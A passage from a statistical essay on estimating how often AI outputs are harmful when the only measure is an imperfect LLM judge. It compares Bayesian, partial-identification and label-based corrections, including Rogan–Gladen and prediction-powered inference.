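1. As verdicts accumulate, the posterior converges to the prior for π conditional on q₀. The ends of the credible interval therefore converge to two fixed numbers, L(q₀) and U(q₀).
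2. If π₀ lies strictly between L(q₀) and U(q₀), the probability that the interval contains it tends to 100%.
3. If π₀ lies outside them, that probability tends to 0%.

The only exception is when the true prevalence exactly equals L(q₀) or U(q₀). Usually, the computed end of the interval then falls just above the true prevalence in about half of samples and just below it in the rest, so coverage approaches about 50%. Under a smooth prior, this exact equality has probability zero.

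For an identified quantity, the 95% credible interval shrinks at the same rate as the estimate's error as data accumulate, so coverage can settle at 95%. The interval for the harm rate stops shrinking, while the error in its endpoints keeps falling. Its coverage therefore approaches either 100% or zero, depending on the true harm rate and the judge's true error rates. Coverage still averages 95% over the prior, because the cases where it approaches 100% have 95% of the prior probability.

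Suppose that 8% of outputs are harmful and that the judge has a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 99.96%, all values that the prior allows. The judge then flags 0.08 × 0.62 + 0.92 × 0.0004 ≈ 5% of outputs. The limiting interval stops at 7.1%, so it excludes the true rate of 8%. With 10,000 verdicts, the credible interval already excludes the true rate in more than 99% of samples. Coverage is better with fewer verdicts, when the interval is wider.

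For the table of 10,000 outputs in the first section, with π = 1.25%, Se = 0.84 and Sp = 0.96, the interval contains the true harm rate almost every time. The two judges produce the same flag rate, so the developer cannot tell which situation they are in.

### Where the intervals fail

An improbable flag rate does not make the interval less reliable. The sensitive-judge prior gives a flag rate of 5% or less a probability of only 1.6%. But Gustafson proves that, among the worlds that share a given flag rate, the limiting 95% interval misses the truth in exactly 5%, weighted by the prior, however improbable that flag rate was in advance. His proof compares the analyst with somebody who knew the flag rate beforehand. The calibration property applies to that person, and after unlimited verdicts the analyst has the same posterior, so it applies to the analyst too.

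The failures come from unusual combinations of error rates. At a 5% flag rate, the equal-tailed interval can lie entirely below the true prevalence only if the judge's sensitivity is below about 70% and its false-positive rate is below about 0.8%. Even then, the interval may contain the truth. For example, it does so when sensitivity is 69% and the false-positive rate is 0.7%, which imply a prevalence of 6.3%. The interval can lie entirely above the truth only if about 97% or more of the flags are false, and it is certain to do so once that share passes about 98%. The combinations that make the interval miss also change with the flag rate, so an analyst cannot use one list of dangerous judges for every flag rate.

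Gustafson also simulated coverage at finite sample sizes for a binary trait that an imperfect test measures. His prior had Se uniform above 0.7, Sp uniform above 0.9 and a flat prevalence, and he used 90% equal-tailed intervals. In all five of his settings the test was positive for 25% of people. The flag-rate equation gives the true prevalences:

| Se | Sp | True prevalence | Coverage tends to |
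|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 28.6% | 100% |
| 0.74 | 0.96 | 30.0% | 100% |
| 0.73 | 0.97 | 31.4% | 100% |
| 0.72 | 0.98 | 32.9% | 0% |
| 0.71 | 0.99 | 34.3% | 0% |

As verdicts accumulate, the credible interval approaches 19.2% to 32.2%, so the results change when the true rate of harm crosses one of those endpoints. A difference of one percentage point in each error rate, far too small to notice without labels, can determine whether the interval eventually always contains the true rate or always misses it.

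Gustafson notes that the interval's coverage converges to zero slowly in practice. With Se = 0.72 and Sp = 0.98, a normal approximation suggests that the interval still contains the truth in about one sample in six after 10,000 observations. A simulation study that stopped at a few hundred observations could therefore report reasonable coverage for an interval that fails with more data.

### Whether the shape inside the region carries information

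The bounds on Se and Sp, combined with a 5% flag rate, confine the prevalence to an identification region from 0 to 8.3%. The posterior also makes some values in that region more plausible than others. It puts 78% of its probability below 5%, although those values make up only 60% of the region. Many econometricians would report only the region.

Gustafson (2014), in *Bayesian inference in partially identified models*, examines how useful the extra detail in the limiting posterior's shape is. He scores a distribution by the logarithm of its density at the true value, since a useful distribution should have high density there, and averages the score over many true values drawn from the prior. He then compares the limiting posterior with two simpler distributions. One is flat across the region, and the other is the original prior for the quantity of interest, cut off at the region's ends.

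His two examples concern the effects of a treatment and an exposure, not prevalence. The first is a randomised trial in which some patients never take the treatment and others always take it, whatever group they are assigned to. The data cannot show how the never-takers would have fared with treatment, so the data determine only a range for the average effect. The second example estimates how much an exposure raises the risk of disease among carriers of a gene, using data on disease and genotype but not on exposure.

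Gustafson says the posterior density at the truth is typically 10% to 15% higher than the density under the simpler distributions, but the components in his tables add up to between 12% and 21%. The posterior must do better on average because the truths were drawn from the same prior used to compute it, so only the size of the gain was in doubt. As a partial check, he drew the truths in the trial example from a very different distribution, in which never-takers and always-takers were often extremely rare. The posterior still did better than the flat distribution.

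He also divides the gain into two parts. The first comes from properly combining the prior with knowledge of the region. The second comes from information in the data beyond the region, which exists only if two datasets can imply the same region but different posteriors. The second part raised the density by 2.4% in the trial example and by 0.3% in the genetic example.

With a single judge, the verdicts provide no information about where in the region the true rate of harm lies. Even unlimited verdicts reveal only the flag rate, q, which can already be calculated from the region because its upper end is q/0.6. An upper end of 8.3%, for example, implies a flag rate of about 5%. The data determine where the region lies, and the prior determines the posterior's shape within it. For flag rates up to 10%, the 95% interval always starts about 2% of the way across the region and ends about 85% of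 the way across.

For the judge that flags 5%, Gustafson's measure gives a gain of between 13% and 14% over a flat distribution on the region. The cut-off prior is the same flat distribution here, because the prior for prevalence is flat. At a true prevalence of 1.25%, the posterior density is 28% higher than the flat density, but at 8% it is 91% lower.

The posterior's shape can be useful even when its interval is unreliable. In the series of studies with prevalences spread evenly on a log scale, the posterior density at the truth is typically 25% higher than the flat density, although the equal-tailed interval contains the truth only 57% of the time. The flat distribution does worse because it gives even more probability to high prevalences. There is a reasonable case for using the shape when the prior has real grounds. But the shape still comes from the prior, so a report would be misleading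 if it presented "78% below 5%" as a finding from the verdicts.

Other Bayesians have made a similar case for problems of this type. Liao and Jiang (2010), in *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models*, prove that the posterior vanishes exponentially fast outside the region and stays positive inside it. In their simulations, a well-chosen prior gave the Bayesian approach advantages. Jiang later argued that prior information can improve a conservative set estimate, particularly when the prior comes from other data. That argument would justify a prior based on an earlier validation study of the judge, but not one chosen for convenience.

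### When updating makes the estimate worse

Neath and Samaniego showed, for a single diagnostic test, that a posterior mean can also end up further from the truth than the prior mean. San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) nonetheless list them among the writers who emphasise the advantages of Bayesian estimation of unidentified quantities over the sampling approach.

Updating on the judge's verdicts never increases the squared error averaged over the prior. After unlimited verdicts, which reveal the judge's flag rate q, the posterior mean of the harm rate π has average squared error E[Var(π | q)]. This is never larger than Var(π), the average squared error of the prior mean. For a particular true value of π, however, updating can make the estimate worse. The posterior mean is closer to the truth than the prior mean only if the truth lies on the posterior mean's side of the midpoint between them.

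A log-uniform prior on prevalence from 0.01% to 100%, combined with the sensitive-judge prior on the error rates, gives an initial estimate of 10.9%. After unlimited verdicts at a 5% flag rate, the estimate falls to 1.0%. It ends up closer to the truth only if the true prevalence is below the midpoint of 5.9%. The verdicts help a great deal if the true prevalence is 1.25%, but if it is 8%, they increase the error from 2.9 percentage points to 7.0, and further verdicts will not reduce it.

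Verdicts can also leave an estimate almost unchanged. Suppose someone is certain that less than 3% of traffic is harmful, considers every lower value equally likely, and has the same beliefs about the judge. Their mean estimate moves only from 1.50% to 1.51%, however many verdicts they collect, because false positives could explain most of the flags at every prevalence they consider possible.

### Intervals with a guarantee

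A frequentist wants an interval that contains the true rate of harm in at least 95% of samples, for all parameter values the assumptions allow. The section on identification showed that such an interval is nearly useless when the assumptions allow a judge no better than chance. Setting minimum values for Se and Sp makes it useful.

If Se is at least 0.6, the prevalence is at most q/0.6, where q is the flag rate. Dividing a 95% upper confidence limit for q by 0.6 therefore gives a 95% upper confidence limit for the prevalence. With 500 flags in 10,000 outputs, the limit for q is about 5.4%, and the interval for the prevalence runs from 0 to about 9.0%.

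This interval's coverage falls to 95% only in the worst case, a judge with 60% sensitivity and no false positives. For the judge with 62% sensitivity and a true prevalence of 8%, coverage is above 99%. Gustafson describes this as a drawback of guaranteeing coverage in the worst case, since coverage in ordinary cases is higher than necessary and the interval is longer than a Bayesian interval.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that this difference is general. In large samples, highest-posterior-density sets leave out parts of the estimated region, while frequentist confidence sets extend beyond it. For the judge, the upper limit is 6.6% for the highest-density interval, 8.3% for the estimated region and 9.0% for the confidence interval. More verdicts bring the confidence limit down towards 8.3%, but the Bayesian limit stays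 below that value.

Moon and Schorfheide recommend publishing the estimated region and information about the conditional prior alongside any credible set. This is good advice for reports on AI judges, because readers could then see that values between 6.6% and 8.3% fit the verdicts and that the credible set excludes them only because of the prior's shape.

### Posteriors for the region

A Bayesian can avoid the dispute over shape by making inferences about the region instead of the prevalence. The flag rate q determines the region, so a posterior for q gives a posterior for the region without a prior on π. *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models* (Kline and Tamer, 2016) develops this idea. It defines probabilities for several kinds of statement, including that a given value could have generated the data and that every such value has some property, which means the true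 value must have it.

With Se at least 0.6, Sp at least 0.9, a flat prior on q and 500 flags in 10,000 outputs, the calculation gives:

| Statement | Probability after 10,000 verdicts | Limit if q is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The prevalence could be 6% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| The prevalence could be 8.2% | 65% | 100% |
| The prevalence could be 9% | 4% | 0% |
| The prevalence must be below 10% | over 99.9% | 100% |
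| The prevalence must be below 5% | under 0.1% | 0% |

In the second row, a prevalence of 8.2% fits the assumptions when q is at least 0.6 × 8.2% = 4.92%, and the posterior probability that q is at least this high is 65%.

More data eventually settle these questions, and the prior on q stops mattering. The exception is a value exactly at the edge of the region, here 8.33%, whose probability keeps varying from sample to sample. Kline and Tamer state that their probabilities do not concern the true value, so "could be 6%" does not mean that 6% is likely. They argue that the region is the proper target because it is all we can learn from the data.

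They also give conditions under which a 95% credible set for the region is a valid 95% confidence set. Their main sufficient condition requires the two ends of the region to vary with the data in separate directions. A single judge doesn't meet it, because both ends depend only on the flag rate, but validity can still be shown directly. The set from 0 to q\*/0.6, where q\* is the posterior's 95% upper limit for q, contains the whole region exactly when q\* is at least q, which happens in about 95% of large samples.

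In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, Tamer and Walker (2026) extend the approach by letting the probability of each response vary with continuous characteristics, without sorting cases into bins. They prove that the posterior for the region concentrates on the true region when the model is correct. Their method could suit a judge whose flag rate changes gradually with transcript length, although the analyst would still have to state assumptions about the judge's errors at each length. Tamer and Walker also use the posterior probability that the region is empty to detect false assumptions. This check can't detect them from a single judge's flag rate, because any flag rate could come from a judge that makes no errors, so the region is never empty.

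*A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) applies Kline and Tamer's credible sets to estimates of treatment effects. For each choice of two numbers describing how badly the usual assumptions might fail, it computes the region in many posterior draws, then widens an estimated region symmetrically until it has the required credibility. Each credible set has its stated probability on its own, but the probability that all of them are right at once may be lower. Upper limits for one judge don't have this problem. Each limit is q\* divided by the minimum sensitivity a reader chooses, so all the limits are correct together whenever q\* is at least q.

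### Allowing many priors

In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) still use probabilities for the true value but replace the single prior with a set of priors. They fix the *revisable* part of the prior, which for the judge is the prior for q, and allow every possible version of the *unrevisable* part, which is the prior for everything else given q.

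Each version of the prior gives its own posterior, and the analyst reports the range. After unlimited verdicts at a 5% flag rate, the posterior mean can be anything from 0 to 8.3%, the same region as before. The probability that prevalence is below 5% can be anything from 0 to 100%, so the 78% from the sensitive-judge prior is just one of the possible values. The probability that prevalence is below 10% is 100% under every version.

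Giacomini and Kitagawa call the smallest probability in the range the *posterior lower probability*. With 500 flags in 10,000 outputs, the lower probability that prevalence is at most 8.5% is about 67%, so anyone who accepts the minimums and the prior for q must give that claim a probability of at least about 67%. Their *robust credible region* has a probability of at least 95% under every version of the unrevisable prior. Here it runs from 0 to about 9.0%, the same as the confidence interval.

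The results are closely connected to Kline and Tamer's. Kline and Tamer explain that the probability that the region lies inside a set is the lowest probability any of these Bayesians could give to the true value being in that set, and the probability that the region overlaps the set is the highest. Giacomini and Kitagawa object that Kline and Tamer's credible sets have no formal Bayesian interpretation and can be wider than necessary. They take no position on whether to use one prior or many, and suggest reporting the results from both.

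Allowing every prior can be too cautious, since that includes the prior of someone who is certain that the judge has exactly the minimum sensitivity and no false positives. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that using a single prior and allowing every prior can both misrepresent what a researcher believes. They instead allow only priors within a chosen distance of a benchmark prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the sensitive-judge prior is the benchmark and the distance is 0.1, the posterior mean after unlimited verdicts can range from roughly 2.4% to 4.2%. The analyst has to choose the distance and cannot use the verdicts to check whether 0.1 was reasonable.

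### From beliefs to decisions

Using many priors instead of one can reverse a practical decision. Suppose a developer can install a filter that removes all the harm but inconveniences users, and considers the inconvenience as bad as having 4% of outputs harmful. The loss is then the prevalence π without the filter and a constant 4% with it.

The expected loss without the filter is 3.3% under the sensitive-judge prior and 11.4% under the cautious-judge prior, so a Bayesian would leave the filter out under the first and install it under the second. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) reviews a rule for people who cannot settle on one prior. The rule, called *conditional gamma-minimax*, is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If the developer accepts the minimums Se = 0.6 and Sp = 0.9 but no particular prior within them,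 the worst case without the filter is 8.3%, so a developer following this rule would also install it.

The rule is easy to apply, but Giacomini and colleagues warn that it may be *inadmissible*, meaning that another rule could do at least as well in every world and better in some. Choosing the whole decision rule before seeing any verdicts avoids this under suitable conditions but is usually much harder to compute.

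The table sets out what somebody can properly claim under each approach after 500 flags in 10,000 outputs.

| Approach | Assumptions | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| One prior | A full distribution for π, Se and Sp | A probability: about 78% that π is below 5%. An expected loss: 3.3% without the filter. |
| Many priors | Minimums for Se and Sp, and a prior for q | A minimum probability: at least 95% that π is below about 9.0%. A worst-case expected loss. |
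| Posterior for the region | The same | A probability about what fits: 95% that no prevalence above about 9.0% is compatible with the flag rate and the minimums. |
| Confidence interval | Minimums for Se and Sp | A guarantee about the method: its intervals contain π in at least 95% of samples in every allowed world. |

Only the single prior gives a probability for every statement about the prevalence, while the confidence interval is the only one with a guarantee that doesn't require a prior. But that guarantee, like the other three claims, depends on the judge catching at least 60% of harmful outputs. If the judge catches only half, as in the missed-harm world where 10% of outputs are harmful, the 95% confidence interval contains the true prevalence in fewer than one sample in a hundred.

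## What a small set of expert labels changes

Every claim about the judge that flags 5% has depended on assumptions about its error rates that we cannot check from its verdicts alone. If experts label a set of outputs as harmful or not, and we treat their labels as correct, we can estimate Se and Sp by comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels. Prevalence is then the only unknown in the flag-rate equation.

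### What different labels measure

A team can get labelled outputs in several ways, and they don't all carry the same information.

- **A random sample of the traffic.** Experts read outputs drawn at random. The share they find harmful estimates π directly, whatever the judge does, and the same labels also measure Se and Sp.
- **Separate sets of harmful and harmless outputs.** A team might collect 50 harmful outputs from user complaints and 200 harmless ones from elsewhere. The team chose that mix, so it carries no information about π. These labels measure only the error rates.
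- **Traffic known to be clean.** Staff might write a few thousand routine conversations that contain nothing harmful. Every flag on them is false, so they measure Sp without an expert reading anything.

Clean traffic is easy to collect and reveals the judge's false-positive rate, one of the two unknown error rates. If the judge flags 3% of clean traffic and 5% of real traffic, harm must account for the other two points, so J·π = 2%, where J is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate and π is prevalence. Prevalence is then at least 2.1%, the value if the judge catches all harm. There is still no upper limit, because if the judge catches very little, it would take a lot of harm to produce those two points. Assuming that sensitivity is at least 0.6 narrows the range to 2.1% to 3.5%. Without the clean traffic, the same assumption allowed anything from 0 to 8.3%.

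Labels on harmful outputs alone give only an upper limit, because false positives could still explain every flag.

### The floor that a label set puts under the uncertainty

Labels restore identification, but a fixed number of them limits how precise the estimate can become. Write f for the false-positive rate, 1 − Sp, so that the formula reads π = (q − f)/(Se − f). Differentiating it shows how a small error δ in each input moves the estimate:

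- an error of δ in q moves it by δ/J,
- an error of δ in Se moves it by −πδ/J,
- an error of δ in Sp moves it by (1 − π)δ/J.

If the three errors are independent, their variances add:

Var(π̂) ≈ [Var(q̂) + π²·Var(Ŝe) + (1 − π)²·Var(Ŝp)]/J².

Lee and colleagues use this formula for their confidence intervals. The first term is q(1 − q)/(nJ²), which disappears as the number of verdicts n grows. The other two depend only on the labels, so they set a floor:

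Var(π̂) ≥ [π²·Var(Ŝe) + (1 − π)²·Var(Ŝp)]/J², approximately.

Suppose the judge flags 40 of 50 outputs that experts labeled harmful and 6 of 200 they labeled harmless. Then its estimated sensitivity is 0.80, its specificity is 0.97, and J, their sum minus 1, is 0.77. A 5% flag rate therefore corrects to (0.05 − 0.03)/0.77 = 2.6%. The standard error of this estimate is 1.56 percentage points with 10,000 verdicts and would still be 1.54 with unlimited verdicts.

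Almost all of that comes from specificity. The estimate of sensitivity is much the rougher of the two, with a standard error of 5.7 points against 1.2, but the formula multiplies its variance by π², which is 0.0007, and multiplies the variance of the specificity by 0.95. Specificity therefore supplies 98% of the floor. This tells a team which labels to buy:

| Labels | Standard error after unlimited verdicts |
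|---|---|
| 50 harmful, 200 harmless | 1.54 points |
| 500 harmful, 200 harmless | 1.53 points |
| 50 harmful, 2,000 harmless | 0.52 points |

(This assumes the extra labels show the same error rates.) For this reason, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends sizing validation budgets on the harmless side when violations are rare.

A large number of verdicts can obscure how few labels a correction relies on. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from two reviews of the same paper were similar, and corrected the results for 65,704 pairs. The correction used 164 labelled pairs, of which the model classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs correctly. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the estimated specificity has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. In any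 group where similar pairs are rare, the corrected figure therefore can't have a standard error much below two points. The study includes this uncertainty in its intervals by redrawing the error rates along with the papers.

Labels also reduce the prior's influence on the estimate. The fully flat prior on π, Se and Sp gave a mean prevalence of 50% after unlimited verdicts, with a standard deviation of 36 points. With the 250 labels above, the same prior gives a mean of about 2.5% and a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Labels can also test assumptions that verdicts alone could not. The cautious-judge prior assumed that the judge wrongly flags at most 1% of harmless outputs. If that were true, six or more false flags in 200 harmless outputs would occur less than 2% of the time.

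### The Santa Clara antibody survey

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the Santa Clara survey of April 2020, in which 50 of 3,330 residents, or 1.5%, tested positive. After adjusting for demographics, the survey's team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had been infected, 50 to 85 times as many people as there were confirmed cases. At that infection rate, the virus would have killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, well below the 0.5% to 1% that others had estimated from areas with outbreaks.

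Gelman and Carpenter reanalysed the raw counts. If the test's specificity were exactly 99.5% and its sensitivity exactly 80%, the corrected prevalence would be 1.3%, with a standard error of 0.3 points. But the evidence for those rates came from labelled samples in validation studies, where the test was negative for 399 of 401 people known to be uninfected and positive for 103 of 122 known to be infected. With uniform priors on prevalence, specificity and sensitivity, the 95% interval for prevalence ran from 0 to 1.8%.

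The interval reaches zero because of the two false positives among the 401 validation tests. If the actual false-positive rate had been 1.5%, enough to explain all 50 positive tests, a validation study of that size would still have found two or fewer false positives about 6% of the time. By the formula above, the standard error was about 0.49 percentage points, and testing an unlimited number of residents would have lowered it only to 0.42.

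Gelman and Carpenter conclude that the data did not strongly support a substantial prevalence. They did not show that the survey's estimate was wrong.

### Whether to correct the judge or just label at random

A team with 250 expert labels could use them on randomly chosen outputs and report the share that are harmful, instead of using them to measure the judge's error rates. If the true prevalence is 2.6%, the standard error of that share is 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.54 points for the corrected judge, even with unlimited verdicts.

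Using expert labels to measure a judge's error rates often saves no labels compared with labelling a random sample directly. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models check one another's answers, giving 56 judge-model pairs. On the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, measuring the judge needed fewer human labels than direct random labelling in only 6 pairs, even with unlimited verdicts and the best possible split of the labels. On MMMU-Pro, which adds images, it needed fewer in none. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many labels as direct labelling. GPT-5.5 was usually correct, so a judge could score well by accepting most of its answers.

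Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85% for the correction to have an advantage at any prevalence at all. The advantage is greatest when half of the cases are positive. For rare harm, with a prevalence of 1.25%, both rates must be above about 98.8%. They tested seven judges against human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two replies. None was accurate enough for the correction to have an advantage, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

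In simulations with 200 labels, 1,000 verdicts, Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7, though, their corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, at every accuracy from 0 to 1. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it, except near the few values where the two kinds of error cancel. On the Chatbot Arena data, with a tenth of the votes used as labels, the corrected intervals contained the models' true win rates 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

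### Combining random labels with verdicts

A team that labels random traffic can still use the judge's verdicts. An expert who reads a random sample of flagged and cleared outputs directly measures w, the harmful share of flagged outputs, and v, the harmful share of cleared ones. With unlimited verdicts, the team also knows q, the share of all outputs that the judge flags. The prevalence of harm is then π = q·w + (1 − q)·v.

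In the example with a 2.6% prevalence, w is 42% and v is 0.55%. Here is what 250 labels buy in each design, assuming unlimited verdicts:

| Use of 250 labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Measure Se and Sp on 50 harmful and 200 harmless outputs | 1.54 points |
| Label random outputs and ignore the judge | 1.01 points |
| Label random outputs and combine them with the verdicts | 0.83 points |
| Label 65 random flagged and 185 random cleared outputs | 0.60 points |

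The last row follows a standard rule, also recommended by Ameur and colleagues, of labelling each kind of output in proportion to how uncertain its true status is. Roughly half of the flagged outputs here are harmful, so each one is nearly seven times as likely as a cleared one to get a label. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, labelling uniformly at random had a variance only about 8% above that of the best design, but with harm as rare as it is here, the variance is nearly twice that of the best design.

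These standard errors understate the uncertainty for samples this small. The 185 cleared outputs would contain one harmful output on average, and quite often none. Even if experts found none, v could still be as high as 1.6%, and the judge could be missing about 1.5 percentage points of prevalence. A team also needs a first round of labels to estimate w and v before it can choose the split.

Chen, Lu and colleagues compared ways of combining the judge's verdicts with the expert labels. One popular method, *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), takes the flag rate and subtracts the average amount by which the verdicts exceed the labels in the labelled sample. A tuned version, PPI++, also adjusts the weight given to the verdicts. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate unless the judge is perfect. PPI++, maximum likelihood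 and the estimate from w and v have even smaller variance, and no standard estimator can improve on them.

They tested this on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and a random tenth of the votes served as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90% intervals for the win rate were:

- 0.27–0.30 for the three best methods,
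- 0.35–0.44 for PPI,
- 0.76–0.96 for Rogan–Gladen.

The gap is large because the judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and Rogan–Gladen divides by J. But a plain interval from the 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. With these judges, the good methods mainly avoided making the estimate worse, and the verdicts added nothing noticeable to the human votes.

Random labels also help when the judge flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues note that the Rogan–Gladen formula then returns zero or less whatever the judge's error rates, as it did for their batch with 23 confirmed defects. But with q = 0, the prevalence equals v, the harmful share of cleared outputs, which experts can estimate by labeling a random sample of them.

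### Squeezing more out of few labels

When labels are very scarce, the estimated error rates can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* limits this by first computing a 75% credible interval for each error rate from the labelled outputs, then fitting the prevalence and the error rates to all the data by maximum likelihood within those intervals. In tests on toxic comments and on unsafe replies from the model Alpaca-7B, this cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Fitting groups of outputs separately, according to the judge's confidence, increased the reduction to about 23% for the toxic comments and over 30% for the Alpaca-7B replies when labels were fewest.

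The method introduces some bias. The paper analyses a simpler version that fixes the error rates at chosen values, and shows that if those values are wrong, more data does not remove the bias. A mistake in the false-positive rate produces (1 − π)/π times as much bias as an equal mistake in sensitivity, where π is the prevalence of harm. At a prevalence of 2.6%, that is 37 times as much. The method improves accuracy modestly, and a team that could get more expert labels for harmless cases would do better to get them.

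Some developers need a yes-or-no answer instead of an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit while keeping the chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model at about 5%. Suppose the limit is 5% harmful traffic. If exactly 5% were harmful, a judge with Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.97 would flag 6.85% of traffic, so a flag rate of 5% would pass easily if we knew Se and Sp. With the 250 labels, the test must allow for errors in both rates, and even with unlimited verdicts it approves only flag rates below 4.91%, so a flag rate of 5% narrowly fails. With 2,000 harmless labels instead of 200, the cut-off rises to 6.1% and the same flag rate passes. Feng and colleagues call the power lost by estimating the error rates the "Oracle Gap", and they found it in every practical method they tried.

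### Using measured error rates as minimums

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer use labels more cautiously, to set minimums for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In their toxicity data, 65% of the 1,000 items were truly toxic, and GPT-4 flagged 56.2%. Its sensitivity was 0.795 and its specificity was 0.871. Taking those two rates as minimums puts the prevalence between 49.7% and 70.7%.

The measured rates could be too high by chance. Replacing them with lower confidence limits of 0.755 and 0.823, which allow for error in both rates for all three judges at once, widens the range to 46.8–74.4%. If the data recorded only how many of the three judges flagged each item, and not which ones, the measured rates would give a range of 34.8–73.1%. Only vote counts survive for a further 28,194 items, and the prevalence among them could be anywhere from 55.4% to 100%.

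Putting GPT-4's measured rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula would return the correct figure of 65%, but only because the rates and the flags come from the same 1,000 items. The range better reflects the uncertainty for new traffic on which the judge might do better than it did on the labelled set, but it isn't guaranteed to contain the true rate if the judge does worse.

### When the labels come from other traffic

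Harm may be more common in a label set collected somewhere else than in the traffic. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate still works in this case if the judge's error rates are the same in both, but the more efficient methods do not. In the set of 50 harmful and 200 harmless outputs, the judge flags 46, so the harm rate exceeds the flag rate by 1.6 percentage points. PPI would add those 1.6 points to the traffic's 5% flag rate and report 6.6% instead of 2.6%. The efficient methods need a random sample of the traffic, or at least one with known sampling probabilities.

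The second difference, in the error rates themselves, defeats every method that borrows them. Ameur and colleagues derive the resulting bias exactly. Written for harm, it is

bias = [π(Se_traffic − Se_labels) + (1 − π)(f_traffic − f_labels)]/J_labels.

If the judge wrongly flags 3% of the labelled harmless outputs but 4% of the harmless outputs in real traffic, the estimate of 2.6% is twice the true figure of 1.3%. More labels from the same source would narrow the uncertainty around the estimate without correcting this error. Fiedler found that even moderate differences in error rates between two models distort comparisons, and in some subjects the distortion is large enough to put the wrong model ahead.

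Differences can be much larger than one point. One of the judges of web-browsing agents mentioned earlier had a sensitivity of 0.840 on the shortest third of runs and 0.182 on the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis, and it doesn't show that length caused the drop. If a harm judge had those sensitivities and no false positives, calibrating it on short runs and applying it to long ones would understate the prevalence of harm in the long runs by a factor of 4.6.

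The natural repair is to measure the error rates separately for each kind of output, but this works only for the kinds that have labels. Ameur and colleagues prove that if the labels reveal neither error rate for some kind of output in the traffic, the overall prevalence is again not identified. Their proof again uses a judge that flags harmful and harmless outputs of that kind equally often. Suppose 90% of the traffic resembles the labelled outputs and 2% of that share is harmful, while the other 10% consists of long agent runs that nobody has labelled. The overall prevalence could then be anything from 1.8% to 11.8%. In their own example, the data allow a success rate between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%, and extrapolating from short runs gave 43.1%, which is outside that range.

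Covering every kind of output takes many labels. One study sorted simulated runs into 48 types by length, task and use of tools, and counted a type as covered once it had five labels of each outcome. The covered types held 21% of the traffic with 600 labels and 81% with 4,800. The average error in the estimated success rate was still 7.7 percentage points.

Labelling a random sample of the traffic being measured avoids this problem. The audit gives every output a known chance of being labelled. A model predicts whether each output succeeded, and the audit corrects the average prediction error using the labelled outputs, each weighted by one over its chance of selection. The estimate is unbiased even if the model predicts poorly. With a random 12% of runs labelled, the average error was 1.8 to 2.0 points. In a separate test with four agents, reusing one pair of error rates for all of them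 produced biases of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts, even though the calibration rates were exactly right on average. The audited estimates had biases below 0.3 points. These results come from simulations, partly based on real data, and nobody has yet run the procedure with live judges.

A team that audits continuously has to account for checking its estimate repeatedly. When Ameur and colleagues recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 runs, it contained the true value at every check in only 54% of trials. A wider interval designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5% of trials, as long as the agent stayed the same. A new model version or a change in traffic would require new labels.

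All of this assumes the labels are correct. In the toxicity data, the three human annotators had sensitivities between 0.79 and 0.86 and specificities between 0.80 and 0.93, not much better overall than GPT-4's. If the annotator with the best specificity read a random sample of traffic in which 1.25% of outputs were harmful, and made errors at the same rates, they would mark about 8% as harmful. Labels can correct a judge's estimate of rare harm only if the labellers' false-positive rate is well below the prevalence, which in practice means having several experts review each output that one of them marks as harmful.
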